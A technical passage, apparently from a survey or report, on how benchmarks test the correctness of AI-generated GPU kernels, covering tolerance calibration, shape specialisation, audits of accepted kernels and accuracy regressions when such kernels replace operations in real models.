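At a boundary size, whether a test catches the bug also depends on the input values. The default test draws numbers between −10 and 10. If the largest number in a row of three is 5, a filler of 0 changes the largest softmax output by at most 0.007, because exp(5) is about 150 times larger than exp(0). Sarkar's FP16 tolerance for softmax was 0.02, so the run would pass. Rows of negative numbers expose the bug much more clearly. For the row (−5, −5, −5), the faulty kernel returns about 0.007 three times instead of 0.333.

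### Setting tolerances from correct kernels

Another way to catch the softmax bug is to tighten the tolerance. Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, derives it from correct kernels. For each operation and dtype, the method runs a correct kernel many times and records the largest error in each run. The new absolute tolerance is

1.5 × (the value that 95% of these errors do not exceed)

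For softmax in FP16, this reduces the tolerance from 0.02 to 0.0000229, a factor of 874. The row of 1,000 zeros in the padding example has an error of about 0.0000234, so it would now narrowly fail.

On seven faulty kernels with correct counterparts, the new tolerances raised the detection rate from 73.2% to 82.4% of 2,467 runs (from 1,805 to 2,034). False alarms rose from 0 to 20 in 1,882 runs of correct kernels. Detection improved most for padding bugs. In FP16, detection of one faulty softmax kernel rose from 28% to 66% of runs. Tighter tolerances could not raise this to 100%, because runs without padding have no error to detect.

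The false-alarm rate could be higher on new data, because Sarkar counted the twenty false alarms on the same runs that had set the tolerances, all on one type of GPU. Sarkar lists a test on separate runs as future work. The method also needs a kernel already known to be correct, which may not exist for a new operation.

*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* calculates the tolerance instead:

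absolute tolerance ≈ 4 · ε · √N · scale

Here ε is the relative rounding error of the dtype (about 0.0000001 in FP32), N is the number of values in the sum, and scale is the size of the values. For a sum of 1,000 numbers, the formula allows an error of roughly 0.001% of the scale. The padding error at that length is 2.3%, far above this limit.

### Size errors in real AI-written kernels

Tests on real code suggest that many kernels work at only one size. *A Contract-Grade Verifier* examined Triton kernels that had already passed another system's tests. Of those it could test at other shapes, 18.1% gave wrong results or failed. It found the same weakness in 37 (17%) of 213 Level 1 kernels from Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer. The tests skipped any shape that the PyTorch reference could not handle.

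Some of the kernels counted in these rates may contain padding or indexing errors, which would be accidental rather than planted. Others may be deliberately specialised, since KernelBench tasks specify only one shape.

A size error can also affect results for the shape that the benchmark tests. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) describes a Sakana kernel for a Level 2 task. After a convolution, the task takes the smallest value across 16 channels, adds up each column of 64 such values, and applies GELU. The kernel adds numbers in pairs, so the number of partial sums halves at each step. The loop stops one step too early, so the kernel adds up only half of each column.

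The wrong sum passes because the GELU that follows turns strongly negative numbers into values close to 0. The smallest of 16 random values is usually negative, so half a column typically adds up to between −10 and −4, and the full column to an even lower number. The error would exceed the 0.01 tolerance only if the half-column sum were above about −2.7. In 400,000 simulated outputs, the sum never rose above −3.7, and the largest error was 0.0005.

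New heights would probably not expose this bug either. If a column has 32 values or fewer, the half the kernel skips is empty and the result is correct. Taller columns have even lower sums, and GELU hides the difference. The test needs different values, such as a convolution bias that makes the column sums positive. Biberstein and colleagues found the error by checking one output position for all possible inputs instead of all positions for a few inputs.

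### Is a kernel for one shape correct?

Benchmark designers disagree about whether kernels that work only at the tested shape are acceptable. Zhang and colleagues consider this specialisation a legitimate optimisation, so they kept the shapes fixed. Ouyang and colleagues also consider it legitimate.

The technical argument for this is strong. A programmer who knows the sizes can choose how many threads to use, how much shared memory to reserve and how large a matrix block to process at once. The GPU can also load four numbers in one instruction if they are aligned in memory, which depends on the tensor's dimensions. GPT-5.5's kernel with the fixed loop over 64 channels ran 2.2 times faster than PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues argue that testing other shapes would measure robustness to shape changes, not the quality of the optimisation.

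Lange and colleagues object that tests with a single configuration are unsuitable for finding general-purpose kernels. *A Contract-Grade Verifier* treats each kernel as a drop-in replacement for a particular PyTorch module, so the kernel has to work wherever the module does. meta-pytorch's *BackendBench* actually replaces PyTorch's core operators with new kernels while existing models run, and checks the kernels with PyTorch's own operator tests, including edge cases.

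Separating speed from correctness resolves some of this disagreement. A kernel can be correct at every size but fast at only a few. When Lange and colleagues timed their kernels on new shapes, the layer normalisation and a small linear layer with ReLU lost some of their speed advantage, while a block from the image classifier ResNet kept it. Losing speed at an unusual size is a normal consequence of optimisation, but returning wrong numbers without warning is much more serious.

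Models also do not always use a known shape to specialise their kernels. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models wrote kernels for ten input sizes. The kernels were about equally likely to be correct at every size, but the models kept choosing the same few settings. For matrix multiplication, three values covered up to 78% of the kernels. Because the best settings depended on the size, these fixed choices made kernels up to 1.76 times slower.

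### Declaring the permitted sizes

Both positions can be right about different tasks, so each task should state which sizes a kernel has to support. In Veit's example for FlashAttention-3, the kernel must support D sizes of 64, 128 and 256 and report an error for any other size. Veit proposes testing each permitted size and its two neighbours, such as 127, 128 and 129. Veit also describes a typical violation, in which a kernel accepts a D of 96 and silently returns wrong values. The proposed tests don't include 96, so a tester should add it.

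With a declared range, most of the disputed kernels are easy to judge.

| Kernel | Correct if the task declares | Wrong if the task declares |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's loop over 64 channels | Up to 64 channels | More than 64 channels |
| GPT-5.5's attention code with loops over 128 features | Up to 128 features | 512 features, the default in the reference's code |
| Softmax with 0 as the filler | Only row lengths that fill a block | Any row length |
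| Sum over half of each column | Columns of up to 32 values | Columns of 64 values, the size in the benchmark |

The attention kernel shows why the range has to be explicit. The benchmark sets the number of features to 128, but the reference defaults to 512. At that size, the kernel would leave out three quarters of the terms in every sum and return the result without raising an error. Someone who reads only the reference could reasonably expect the kernel to handle 512.

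Tests should cover a range of values as well as a range of sizes. The GPT-5.5 ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged at the tested shape is wrong whenever the task permits negative numbers.

The code also has to enforce the range. A specialised kernel can check the shape first and, if the shape is outside that range, report an error or call the original PyTorch operation. Biberstein and colleagues point out that torch.compile and JAX, another widely used library for neural networks, also produce code specialised to particular shapes. Both check the shape on each call and prepare another version if the existing one does not fit, so users get the speed of specialised code without running it at a size it cannot handle.

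Ranges can also cover tasks with variable dimensions. PyTorch's `torch.export.Dim` lets a programmer name a dimension and set its minimum and maximum. *MusaCoder* (2026), which trains models to write GPU kernels, uses it to derive formulas for the shapes of intermediate tensors. It adds these shapes to the training examples because models often made mistakes when inferring them from the PyTorch code. A test program could use the same declaration to choose sizes at both ends of the range and around each power of two between them.

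A task designer can still declare an input range that is too narrow. *Omokage* (2026), a study of AI agents that optimise kernels for scientific computing, therefore uses a stricter audit rule. An algorithm fails the audit if it is correct only because of a special property of the inputs, such as being small integers, even if the task's contract permits only such inputs. The auditor must consider the kernel's general purpose and name inputs that would expose the specialisation.

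That rule would reject many useful kernels if it were applied to sizes. A company that runs one model with 128 features per layer doesn't need code that handles 512. A kernel meant for wider use should handle the range of sizes used by the programs that will call it. *BackendBench* already takes the shapes for its speed tests from popular models on Hugging Face, and a benchmark could use the same shapes, plus boundary sizes, for its correctness tests.

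## Audits of kernels that benchmarks had accepted

Researchers developed most of these tests on a few striking cases or on bugs they had planted. Sarkar built his 24 kernels by hand, for example, so they can't be used to estimate the error rate of real AI-written code. Between August and November 2026, two teams ran broader tests on large collections of kernels that had passed a benchmark's checks. Between 4% and 91% of these kernels failed, depending on what the researchers counted as a failure.

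### Twelve checks on 2,638 kernels

In August, Rishi Shah and Rishav Shrestha published the verifier described in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*. They ran it on kernels from Dr. Kernel, a project that trains models to write Triton code. The project had released 8,920 training examples, each ending in a finished kernel.

Shah and Shrestha selected seven types of operation, such as matrix multiplication and softmax. They excluded kernels that had no recorded speedup, had no floating-point input to vary, or failed because of the compiler or the test software, which left 2,638 kernels. They took a recorded speedup to mean that Dr. Kernel's tests had accepted the kernel, because the release doesn't record correctness separately.

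| Check | Requirement | Kernels that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Correct on random and extreme inputs, such as zeros and 1,000,000 | 608 |
| Gradients | Correct gradients as well as outputs | did not apply |
| Shapes | Correct at other sizes | 420 |
| Order of addition | Errors no larger than rounding explains | 351 |
| Repeatability | Identical bits in five runs | 126 |
| Difficult sums | Correct on inputs that expose a bad order of addition | 136 |
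| Dtypes | Correct in FP32, FP16 and BF16 | 287 |
| Running total | FP32 total when adding FP16 numbers | 352 |
| NaN and infinity | Same positions as in the reference output | 868 |
| Subnormals | Same treatment of extremely small numbers as the reference | 238 |
| Device | Output on the same device as the input | 45 |
| Hardware limits | Compiled code fits the GPU's registers and memory | did not apply |

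The check on running totals targets a common shortcut, which is to keep the total in FP16 instead of FP32. A kernel that adds 4,096 ones this way, one at a time, stops at 2,048, because adding 1 no longer changes an FP16 total of that size. In FP32 this doesn't happen until 16,777,216, so the total reaches 4,096, which FP16 can store exactly.

To check how a kernel handles NaN and infinity, the program puts these values at known positions in the input and compares where they appear in the two outputs. A kernel can easily get this wrong. For example, ReLU might be written as "return x if x is greater than 0, otherwise return 0". The comparison is false when x is NaN, so this code returns 0, whereas PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN.

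In total, 1,639 kernels (62.1%) failed at least one check. Shah and Shrestha put more weight on a smaller group of 1,043 (39.5%) whose faults would be errors however loose the tolerance. These kernels replaced NaN or infinity with ordinary numbers, gave different results in different runs, crashed, or returned memory that they later reused. One matrix multiplication with a recorded speedup of 4.04× returned the same block of memory on every call, so each new result overwrote the previous one.

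The 39.5% depends heavily on the NaN and infinity check. Without it, the group shrinks to 229 kernels, or 8.7%. Of these, 126 are included because their output varied between runs, which also happens in correct kernels that use atomic adds. That leaves 103 kernels, or 3.9%. Sixty-two of those failed to run, and Shah and Shrestha acknowledge that the test software may have caused some of these failures.

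Whether a lost NaN counts as an error depends on how people use the kernel. During training, a NaN is often the first sign that something has gone wrong. When Shah and Shrestha trained a model, a badly chosen parameter produced a NaN near step 250, and they found the fault because their kernel had passed the NaN on. Many attention layers also take minus infinity as a normal input, which marks positions to ignore. But some kernels may only ever receive finite numbers, and their developers may not have intended to support NaN or infinity.

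The smaller group also leaves out most kernels that return wrong numbers, because deciding whether a number is wrong requires a tolerance. Excluding the NaN and infinity check, 42.9% of the kernels failed at least one check.

### Are the checks too strict?

Checks this demanding might fail almost any kernel, so Shah and Shrestha tried to rule this out in several ways. The program accepted the correct reference and rejected all 19 deliberately broken kernels they wrote.

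Shah and Shrestha also ran seven of their own kernels as positive controls (kernels that should pass), and all seven passed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they had used six of the seven to set the thresholds. The shape check also applied to only one of the kernels. Another kernel, which didn't check that two of its inputs had matching sizes, had originally failed the shape check. They added a size check to both that kernel and its reference, after which the shape check no longer applied to it.

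The thresholds were tested by adding errors of known size to correct results. For the value check, the threshold of 0.00004 was well above the relative errors of correct kernels, which were about 0.0000003, and well below those of wrong kernels, which started at about 0.0024. Only the check on difficult sums had a thin margin, with its threshold just a factor of 1.2 below the errors it should catch.

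Shah and Shrestha wrote their own copy of KernelBench's standard check, and it agreed with the original code on 98.5% of 1,030 kernels. This confirms that they copied the check accurately, but it is not evidence that their stricter verdicts are right.

They also point out that the standard check accepted 1,487 kernels that their program rejected, but rejected only 14 that their program accepted. A test that was merely stricter would produce this one-sided pattern, since it rejects more kernels and rarely accepts one that a looser test has rejected. This contradicts their view that such a test would disagree in both directions.

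Shah and Shrestha traced 31 disputed kernels by hand and judged 16 to be clearly broken. Another eight had real errors that might be acceptable at a looser tolerance, and seven fell outside the study's scope. They picked cases from every type of failure instead of sampling at random, so these proportions don't apply to all 1,487 disputed kernels. Still, the audit suggests that the 62.1% includes some kernels that a person would not call wrong.

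The result also depends on which collection of kernels is tested. When the two researchers tested 213 kernels from Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer, every kernel failed at least one precision check, because the code supports only FP32. Excluding those checks, 43 (20.2%) failed, mostly at new shapes. Only one returned wrong values on varied inputs. None of the listed failures involved losing a NaN or infinity, which was the most common fault in the Triton kernels.

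### Planting faults to measure a test

An audit can find only the faults its tests detect. Mutation testing measures how many faults a test misses. Researchers take a correct program, make one small change that introduces a fault, and check whether the test detects it. They repeat this thousands of times and report the share of faults detected.

Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined KernelBench's correctness checks in *Measuring the Checker*. They started with correct CUDA code for 188 tasks and used fixed rules to create 10,303 altered versions. One rule replaces a plus sign with a minus sign, and another removes a barrier, the instruction that makes threads wait for each other. Some changes don't affect the result, so the researchers counted only the 7,384 faults that at least one valid input exposes.

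KernelBench's five random inputs, with the original tolerance of 0.01, missed 16.9% of these faults.

| Type of fault | Example | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Minus instead of plus | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Two axes swapped | 14.4% |
| Meaning | Wrong choice between equal maxima | 14.9% |
| Boundaries | Last elements skipped | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | Barrier removed | 27.8% |
| Precision | Total kept in FP16 | 78.6% |

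Random inputs expose most arithmetic faults because nearly every output changes, while regular sizes and a loose tolerance hide many boundary and precision faults.

In *KernelMutate*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) planted faults in a different set of kernels and got a similar result. Five random inputs missed 77 of 616 faults, or 12.5%. Structured inputs, such as extreme values or mostly zeros, exposed 69 of those 77. The 616 exclude 450 other altered programs that the researchers could neither distinguish from the original nor show to be equivalent to it.

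These percentages are not the share of accepted kernels that are wrong, which also depends on how many of the submitted kernels are faulty. Suppose 20 of 100 candidates contain a detectable fault, and the test misses 16.9% of them and accepts all 80 correct candidates. It accepts about 83 kernels, of which three, or 4%, are faulty. If 50 of the 100 candidates are faulty, the share rises to 14%. Both figures assume that real faults resemble the planted ones.

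Du and colleagues also used the planted faults to choose better inputs. Two of these inputs per task detected 98.0% of the faults, compared with 83.1% for KernelBench's five. The chosen inputs also detected 94.8% of faults that had not been used to select them.

Their method also separates the effects of the two changes to correctness testing in KernelBench-Verified, which Zhang and colleagues had not done. The altered inputs raised detection by 4.0 percentage points and the tighter tolerance by 4.5, for a total of 8.5.

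Extreme inputs can make a test reject correct kernels even without NaN or infinity. In a long sum of positive and negative numbers, the terms can largely cancel and leave a small total. The rounding error still depends on the size of the terms, so it can exceed a relative tolerance, which depends on the size of the total. In a sum of 4,096 products, inputs about 300 times larger than normal were enough to make a correct kernel fail. Random inputs spanning six orders of magnitude caused 107 rejections of correct kernels.

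Du and colleagues found two Level 3 tasks that no such test can judge. When they ran each task's PyTorch reference in FP32 and again in FP64, the two results differed by more than KernelBench's tolerance, so passing or failing either task is weak evidence of a kernel's quality.

### What a fuller suite found in 548 accepted kernels

For the main part of *KernelMutate*, Li and colleagues collected 838 released CUDA kernels from CUDA-L1, the AI CUDA Engineer and a set of KernelBench samples. They first tested each kernel on five random inputs, with an FP32 tolerance of 0.0001. Of these kernels, 548 passed, 177 failed and 113 received no verdict.

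They then ran a fuller suite of up to 32 calls per kernel. Most calls used FP32 inputs with unusual values, including very large or small numbers and different patterns of signs and zeros. Others used FP16 and BF16. Of the 548 accepted kernels, 136 (24.8%) failed at least one FP32 call, and another 362 (66.1%) failed only in FP16 or BF16.

Only three of the 548 kernels failed when tested on 32 ordinary random inputs instead of five, but 132 failed on 32 inputs designed to test boundary values.

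The 362 kernels that failed only in FP16 or BF16 are mostly harmless, because 359 of them stopped with an error on the lower-precision input instead of returning a wrong result. One of these kernels replaces the ReLU operations in LeNet-5, a small image classifier. It matched the reference on 48 FP32 inputs but rejected FP16 and BF16 inputs before starting any custom code.

There is also no known promise that these kernels would accept the inputs they refused. The KernelBench samples come from an evaluation in FP32, and Li and colleagues found no evidence that the developers of the other two collections had promised FP16 or BF16 support. The refusals matter only to someone who wants to use a kernel wherever the original PyTorch operation works. The other three of the 362 cases are more serious because the kernels ran and returned outputs that didn't match the reference.

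The 136 FP32 failures are of different kinds. One ReLU kernel from CUDA-L1 overwrites its input with the result. The overwrite changes nothing when every number is non-negative, as in KernelBench's test, but with mixed signs it altered half of a 1.6-billion-element tensor. Any later step that needed the original input would get the wrong data.

Other cases are much less worrying. For example, another CUDA-L1 kernel failed because 403 of its 277 million outputs had errors above the tolerance when the inputs were very large. The largest error was 0.0002.

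Some of the 136 flagged kernels may be correct. When Li and colleagues ran the fuller suite on Sarkar's collection, it caught all ten planted bugs but also flagged seven of the 16 correct kernels, each time on FP32 inputs close to the largest number the format can hold. Testing with five ordinary random inputs caught the same ten bugs without a false alarm. The 24.8% is therefore the share of kernels that differ from PyTorch somewhere in a very wide range of inputs, and the share with a serious fault is probably lower.

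### Custom code that never runs

A kernel can also pass because the test never runs it. One of the KernelBench samples, a program for the image classifier MobileNetV1, contains a custom CUDA function that fuses three operations, but the program's main function calls only ordinary PyTorch layers. The program passed all 24 scored tests in the fuller suite because PyTorch did all the computation.

When Li and colleagues connected the custom function, the next layer stopped with an error. For a batch of 10 images, the function should have returned a tensor of shape 10 by 32 by 112 by 112. It returned one of shape 32 by 224 by 224 because the code ignored the batch and didn't halve the image's height and width. No choice of input values or tolerance could have exposed this bug while the function remained unused.

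The researchers found this in a separate experiment that required evidence that the custom code had run. Other programs contained only a placeholder, had settings that turned the custom computation off, or offered no way to call it. Of the 838 kernels, 665 gave a usable FP32 comparison. Of these, 635 gave matching results on every input tested, and the other 30 (4.5%) gave a different result or crashed. This rate is much lower than 24.8% partly because the tolerance was 0.01 and most inputs were ordinary random ones.

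A program can also run PyTorch instead of its custom code when that code fails to compile. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a second study by much the same team, describes a CUDA-L1 program whose custom convolution didn't compile on the team's system. The program switched to PyTorch's convolution without reporting a problem, and it was accepted by three of the study's six validators, the programs that decide whether to accept a candidate. Of 46 CUDA-L1 programs whose custom code failed to compile, at least 17 ran PyTorch instead.

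Although this kind of fallback can be sensible in a finished product, where users still get the right answer, in a benchmark it gives the AI system credit for untested code. A validator should therefore record which kernels the GPU runs and report a compilation failure even if the final output is correct.

### KernelAudit's test of six validators

*KernelAudit* covers 716 candidate kernels from seven collections, including 60 controls built to break its rules. Its six validators include KernelBench's check, Sakana's robust-kbench and the checks that several teams use when training models. The researchers used the released code for four validators and reconstructed the other two from published descriptions.

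A candidate passes the audit if its output is correct, its custom code does the main computation, and the measured time includes all the work. The audit passed 172 candidates, failed 397 and was inconclusive for 147.

The second requirement needs its own test, because a program that calls a library still gives the right output. The audit first looks for PyTorch operations that appear to do a large part of the work. It replaces their results with random noise and runs the program again. If the final output changes by more than 0.1%, the program depends on those operations. The audit also compares the names of the kernels that run on the GPU with a list of 23,666 kernel names from two NVIDIA libraries, which catches library calls that bypass PyTorch.

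Of the accepted candidates with a clear verdict, 51.7% to 66.9% failed the audit, depending on the validator. These figures include the deliberately built controls. For kernels from CUDA-L1 and the AI CUDA Engineer alone, the range was 56.1% to 70.8%.

The audit found forbidden library use in 51.9% to 67.5% of the accepted CUDA-L1 and AI CUDA Engineer kernels. It found wrong outputs in only 4.0% to 10.1%, so most of these failures did not involve them.

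The ban on library use was the researchers' own rule. KernelBench lets a candidate replace only some of a task's operations, and the prompts for CUDA-L1 and the AI CUDA Engineer did not generally forbid libraries. Using NVIDIA's library for matrix multiplication and writing a custom kernel for the remaining steps may be a good engineering decision, but the speedup is then weaker evidence of the model's ability to write kernels.

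One hand-written kernel from robust-kbench shows how much this rule matters. It computes part of the language model Llama and spends 99.6% of its GPU time in NVIDIA's library. All six validators accepted it, but the audit failed it. Two human reviewers considered it acceptable because its description says the matrix multiplications are unchanged.

The reviewers examined 120 candidates without seeing the audit's verdicts, and a third person settled their disagreements. The reviewers allowed library use if the program declared it. The audit caught an estimated 96% of the candidates they considered defective, but it also failed 37% of those they considered sound. By their standards, 44.2% to 51.6% of the accepted CUDA-L1 and AI CUDA Engineer kernels were defective. This range includes kernels with undeclared library use as well as those with wrong results.

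The audit found no false timings, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because the audit also missed the one control that hid its work in a second stream.

Validators also wrongly rejected between 5.2% and 12.2% of the 172 candidates that passed the audit. In training, such a mistake would deny a model credit for a good kernel.

Li and colleagues also compared the validators by using each to choose one of five candidate kernels for each of 232 tasks. The existing validators found an acceptable candidate for 40% to 91% of the tasks, but human reviewers judged 15% to 41% of the chosen kernels defective. The audit chose a kernel for only 62 tasks, or 27%. Reviewers judged one of these kernels defective and had not examined another. The audit chose so few largely because evidence was missing, which left 68% of the candidates without a clear verdict.

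### Why the rates differ

All three studies report more than one rate, and the differences within each study are as large as those between them.

| Study | Accepted kernels | What counts as a failure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* | 2,638 Triton kernels | Any failed check | 62.1% |
| | | A fault no tolerance can excuse | 39.5% |
| | | The same, without the NaN and infinity check | 8.7% |
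| *KernelMutate* | 548 CUDA kernels | A failure in any of three dtypes | 90.9% |
| | | A failure in FP32 | 24.8% |
| *KernelAudit* | 214 to 329 CUDA kernels, depending on the validator | Any broken requirement | 56.1–70.8% |
| | | A wrong output | 4.0–10.1% |

The choice of input values probably explains most of the gap between 24.8% and 4.0–10.1%. Both studies include kernels from CUDA-L1 and the AI CUDA Engineer. In those two collections alone, *KernelMutate* found FP32 failures in 33 of 125 accepted kernels (26%), so the additional KernelBench samples did not cause the higher rate.

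The tolerance doesn't explain it either, because *KernelAudit* sets its tolerances from the rounding error of the reference, which often makes them stricter than the 0.0001 in *KernelMutate*. But where *KernelAudit* gives details of its tests, 14 of the 16 use the task's own input generator, while *KernelMutate* deliberately tests far beyond those inputs.

The error rate an audit finds also depends on which kernels it samples. Among the AI CUDA Engineer's kernels, Shah and Shrestha found wrong values in one of 213, while *KernelAudit* reports wrong outputs in 35 of 229. Shah and Shrestha took the first Level 1 kernels in Sakana's archive that met their conditions. Because the archive has roughly 70 kernels per task, their sample may cover only a few tasks. The *KernelAudit* sample appears to have one kernel per task and includes the more complex levels.

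The 4% to 10% with wrong outputs is the most relevant estimate for someone who wants to run a kernel on the shapes and kinds of values it was written for. The *KernelMutate* experiment that checked whether custom code had run gave a similar figure, 4.5%. Someone who wants to replace a PyTorch operation everywhere should expect many more problems, because the kernel must also handle new sizes, other dtypes, NaN and infinity.

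Even 4% is high for a library with hundreds of kernels, and a benchmark that keeps the fastest candidate may select faulty ones more often than that.

These estimates may not hold for newer systems. Most of the CUDA kernels come from collections released in 2025, and today's models make fewer simple mistakes but write much longer programs. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) reports that AI agents wrote kernels for SOL-ExecBench with a median length of about 7,000 lines, and says that a person can't audit them as fast as the agents write them. A hand audit like that of the 31 disputed Triton kernels would take far longer on code of that size.

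## Accuracy regression after a faster kernel is put into a model

The audits tested kernels on their own, but most people want a faster kernel for a particular model and need to know whether that model still answers as well as before. An accuracy regression is a fall in a model's task accuracy after someone replaces part of its code. Wang, Ni and colleagues put 1,160 published kernels into 13 models to see how often this happens (*Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization*, November 2026). Every kernel had already passed KernelBench's standard tolerance test.

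### How a small error reaches the answer

A language model passes its input through dozens of layers, each working on the output of the one before. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (Zhu, Thai and colleagues, 2026) traced how errors build up across these layers. Most kernels calculate in FP32 and then round the result to 16 bits when they write it to memory, which adds a small error each time. Each layer also inherits errors from earlier layers and from values stored for earlier words. In Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the total squared error grew exponentially with depth.

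The model usually picks the option with the highest probability. A small error can change its choice if the top two options have probabilities of 0.41 and 0.39, but the same error won't if they have 0.90 and 0.05. On a set of medical exam questions, Zhu and colleagues found that answers rarely changed while the accumulated error stayed below a threshold, and changed much more often above it.

Wang and colleagues show this with a GELU kernel that passed the test in BF16. When it replaced every GELU in the image classifier ViT-Base, the model's top prediction for one photograph changed from sea lion to weasel.

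The values inside a real model can also be very different from a benchmark's random numbers, many of which lie between 0 and 1. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 5,000 texts through 27 versions of open models. The largest values were 17,664 in Qwen3-8B and 245,760 in Google's Gemma-3-4B. The largest finite number in FP16 is 65,504, and anything much bigger becomes infinity. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that Gemma-3 models have produced infinities in FP16 for this reason. A test on numbers between 0 and 1 may never come near that limit.

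Input shapes in a real model also differ from those in kernel tests. In *FastKernels* (2026), Oliaro, Lee and colleagues put the winning kernels of five AI systems into 11 models that handled real requests. Each system had produced two sets of kernels, which made 110 combinations, and only 22 of them ran correctly without changes. Of the failures with a known cause, 86% were conflicts with the compiler or crashes on shapes that had not appeared in the kernel tests. Some kernels, for example, were written for a fixed batch size, but batch size changes constantly on a real server. Other sets passed every kernel test and still ruined the model's output. One made the image generator FLUX produce pictures with texture but no objects.

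Tightening the tolerance helps only up to a point. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, planted five kinds of rounding mistake in the last step of a matrix multiplication with 8-bit integers. Each mistake moved an output by at most one step, to the next number that BF16 can represent. Two correct kernels can also differ by that much, so a tolerance has to allow it, and four of the five mistakes went undetected by every check.

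A difference of one step can change what a model writes. When Chen swapped one correct kernel for another, the generated text changed for all eight test prompts. Restricting the scale factors to powers of two made the two kernels produce identical text for all eight prompts in models of three sizes. Multiplying by a power of two normally causes no rounding, so the test can require outputs to match bit for bit.

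### Changed answers and lost accuracy

Wang and colleagues ran each model on the same inputs, once with the original kernel and once with the new one, and compared the final answers. An *output change* is any answer that differs between the two runs. A *negative flip* is a correct answer that becomes wrong with the new kernel. The *accuracy change* is the accuracy with the new kernel minus the accuracy with the original.

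Suppose a model answers seven of ten questions correctly. After the replacement, it gets question 2 wrong instead of right, gets question 5 right instead of wrong, and gives a different wrong answer to question 9. Three outputs have changed (30%) and one of them is a negative flip (10%), but accuracy is still 70%, because

accuracy change = (wrong-to-right answers − right-to-wrong answers) ÷ number of questions

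*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in compressed language models: some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, while accuracy stayed similar. Counting the changes does not show whether they help or hurt. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) reports that the distance between a compressed model's output probabilities and the original's consistently predicted how many answers would differ, but only sometimes predicted whether the differences were improvements.

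### 2,739 replacements

The 13 models include four language models, five image classifiers and two speech recognisers. Each replacement swapped one operation, such as softmax or a linear layer, for one kernel everywhere the operation occurred in the model. The kernels came from CUDA-L1 and the public KernelBench leaderboard.

| Result | Share of 2,739 replacements |
|---|---|
| At least one output changed | 55.28% |
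| At least one negative flip | 41.66% |
| More than 10% of outputs changed | 9.1% |
| Accuracy moved by no more than 0.5 points | 94.7% |
| Accuracy fell by more than 0.5 points | 4.4% |
| Accuracy fell by more than 1 point | 2.3% |
| Accuracy fell by more than 50 points | 0.4% (11 replacements) |

The 55.28% sounds worse than it is, because the median replacement changed only 0.07% of outputs. Harmless changes can affect more answers than that. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran the same command twice with Llama 3.1 8B, and 1.3% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Using a different GPU, one GPU instead of eight, or other software to run the model switched 2.4% to 2.8%. None of these changes significantly reduced accuracy.

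The share of changed answers depended heavily on the number format. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the median replacement in Qwen3-8B changed no answers in FP32, 2.4% in FP16 and 18% in BF16. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) notes that BF16 rounds eight times more coarsely than FP16. The task also mattered. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the BF16 median for the same model was only 0.9%. The model picks one letter on MMLU, but on GSM8K it writes out a solution, and one different word can change everything after it. Even with 18% of GSM8K answers changed, the median accuracy loss was only 0.2 points.

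Accuracy changed by more than 1 point in 72 replacements. It fell in 64 of them, with a median loss of 12.6 points, and rose in eight, with a median gain of 1.17 points. Harmless rounding would not produce such a lopsided result.

The model's confidence in its original answers helps to separate rounding differences from serious faults. Wang and colleagues measured this confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely options. Among replacement kernels that changed up to 1% of outputs, 95.5% of the changes were on inputs with a gap below 0.05, though only 11.3% of inputs had a gap that small. Among those that changed more than 10% of outputs, 62.4% of the answers with a gap of at least 0.5 changed too. Changes to many confident answers are therefore a reason to look for a bug in the new kernel.

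Six of the 11 largest losses come from two kernels for the image classifier ConvNeXT, each tested in three dtypes. The other five all involve Gemma-4-E4B on MMLU. Because the losses do not come from 11 separate faults, the 0.4% figure is a poor estimate of how often a new kernel would severely reduce a model's accuracy.

### Invalid scores in Gemma

In the worst case, Gemma-4-E4B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.0% to 5.5% in BF16. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. A score of 5.5% suggests that the model mostly failed to give a valid answer.

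This happened in a closely related FP16 case. The kernels replaced the model's output layer, a matrix multiplication that scores every possible next word. Two of the three kernels tested reduced accuracy by 59.5 points. For 840 of the 1,000 questions, at least one option's score was infinite or NaN, so the model had no valid prediction. The third kernel changed no answers.

Wang and colleagues do not establish where the invalid scores came from. The huge values in Gemma-3 could overflow in FP16, which has a maximum of 65,504. This would explain the worst case, which ran in BF16, only if the kernel converts numbers to FP16 internally, because BF16 covers almost the same range as FP32. Gemma-4-E4B also lost up to 13.0 points in FP32. In addition, the model normalises its values just before the output layer, which should remove the most extreme ones.

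### What is known about the ConvNeXT kernels

ConvNeXT's accuracy on the image set ImageNet-V2 fell by about 52 points with two of the three kernels for its linear layers. These two kernels changed about 68.5% of the predictions, and the final scores were off by 0.80 on average. With the third kernel, the scores were off by at most 0.003 on average and accuracy did not change.

For one of the bad runs, the researchers compared the original kernel with the new one at each of the 72 linear operations that ConvNeXT performs per batch of images. They gave both kernels the same input each time, so that errors from earlier layers could not affect the comparison. The outputs differed in 66 of the 72 operations. The first difference, at the second operation, was at most 0.0000081, far below the FP32 tolerance of 0.0001.

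They also compared the code and found that the two bad kernels use the GPU's x axis for the columns of the output and its y axis for the rows, while the good kernel does the reverse. Swapping the axes changes which thread computes each number and the order in which the GPU reads memory. It should not by itself change the answer, because all three kernels multiply and add the same numbers and write each result to the same place.

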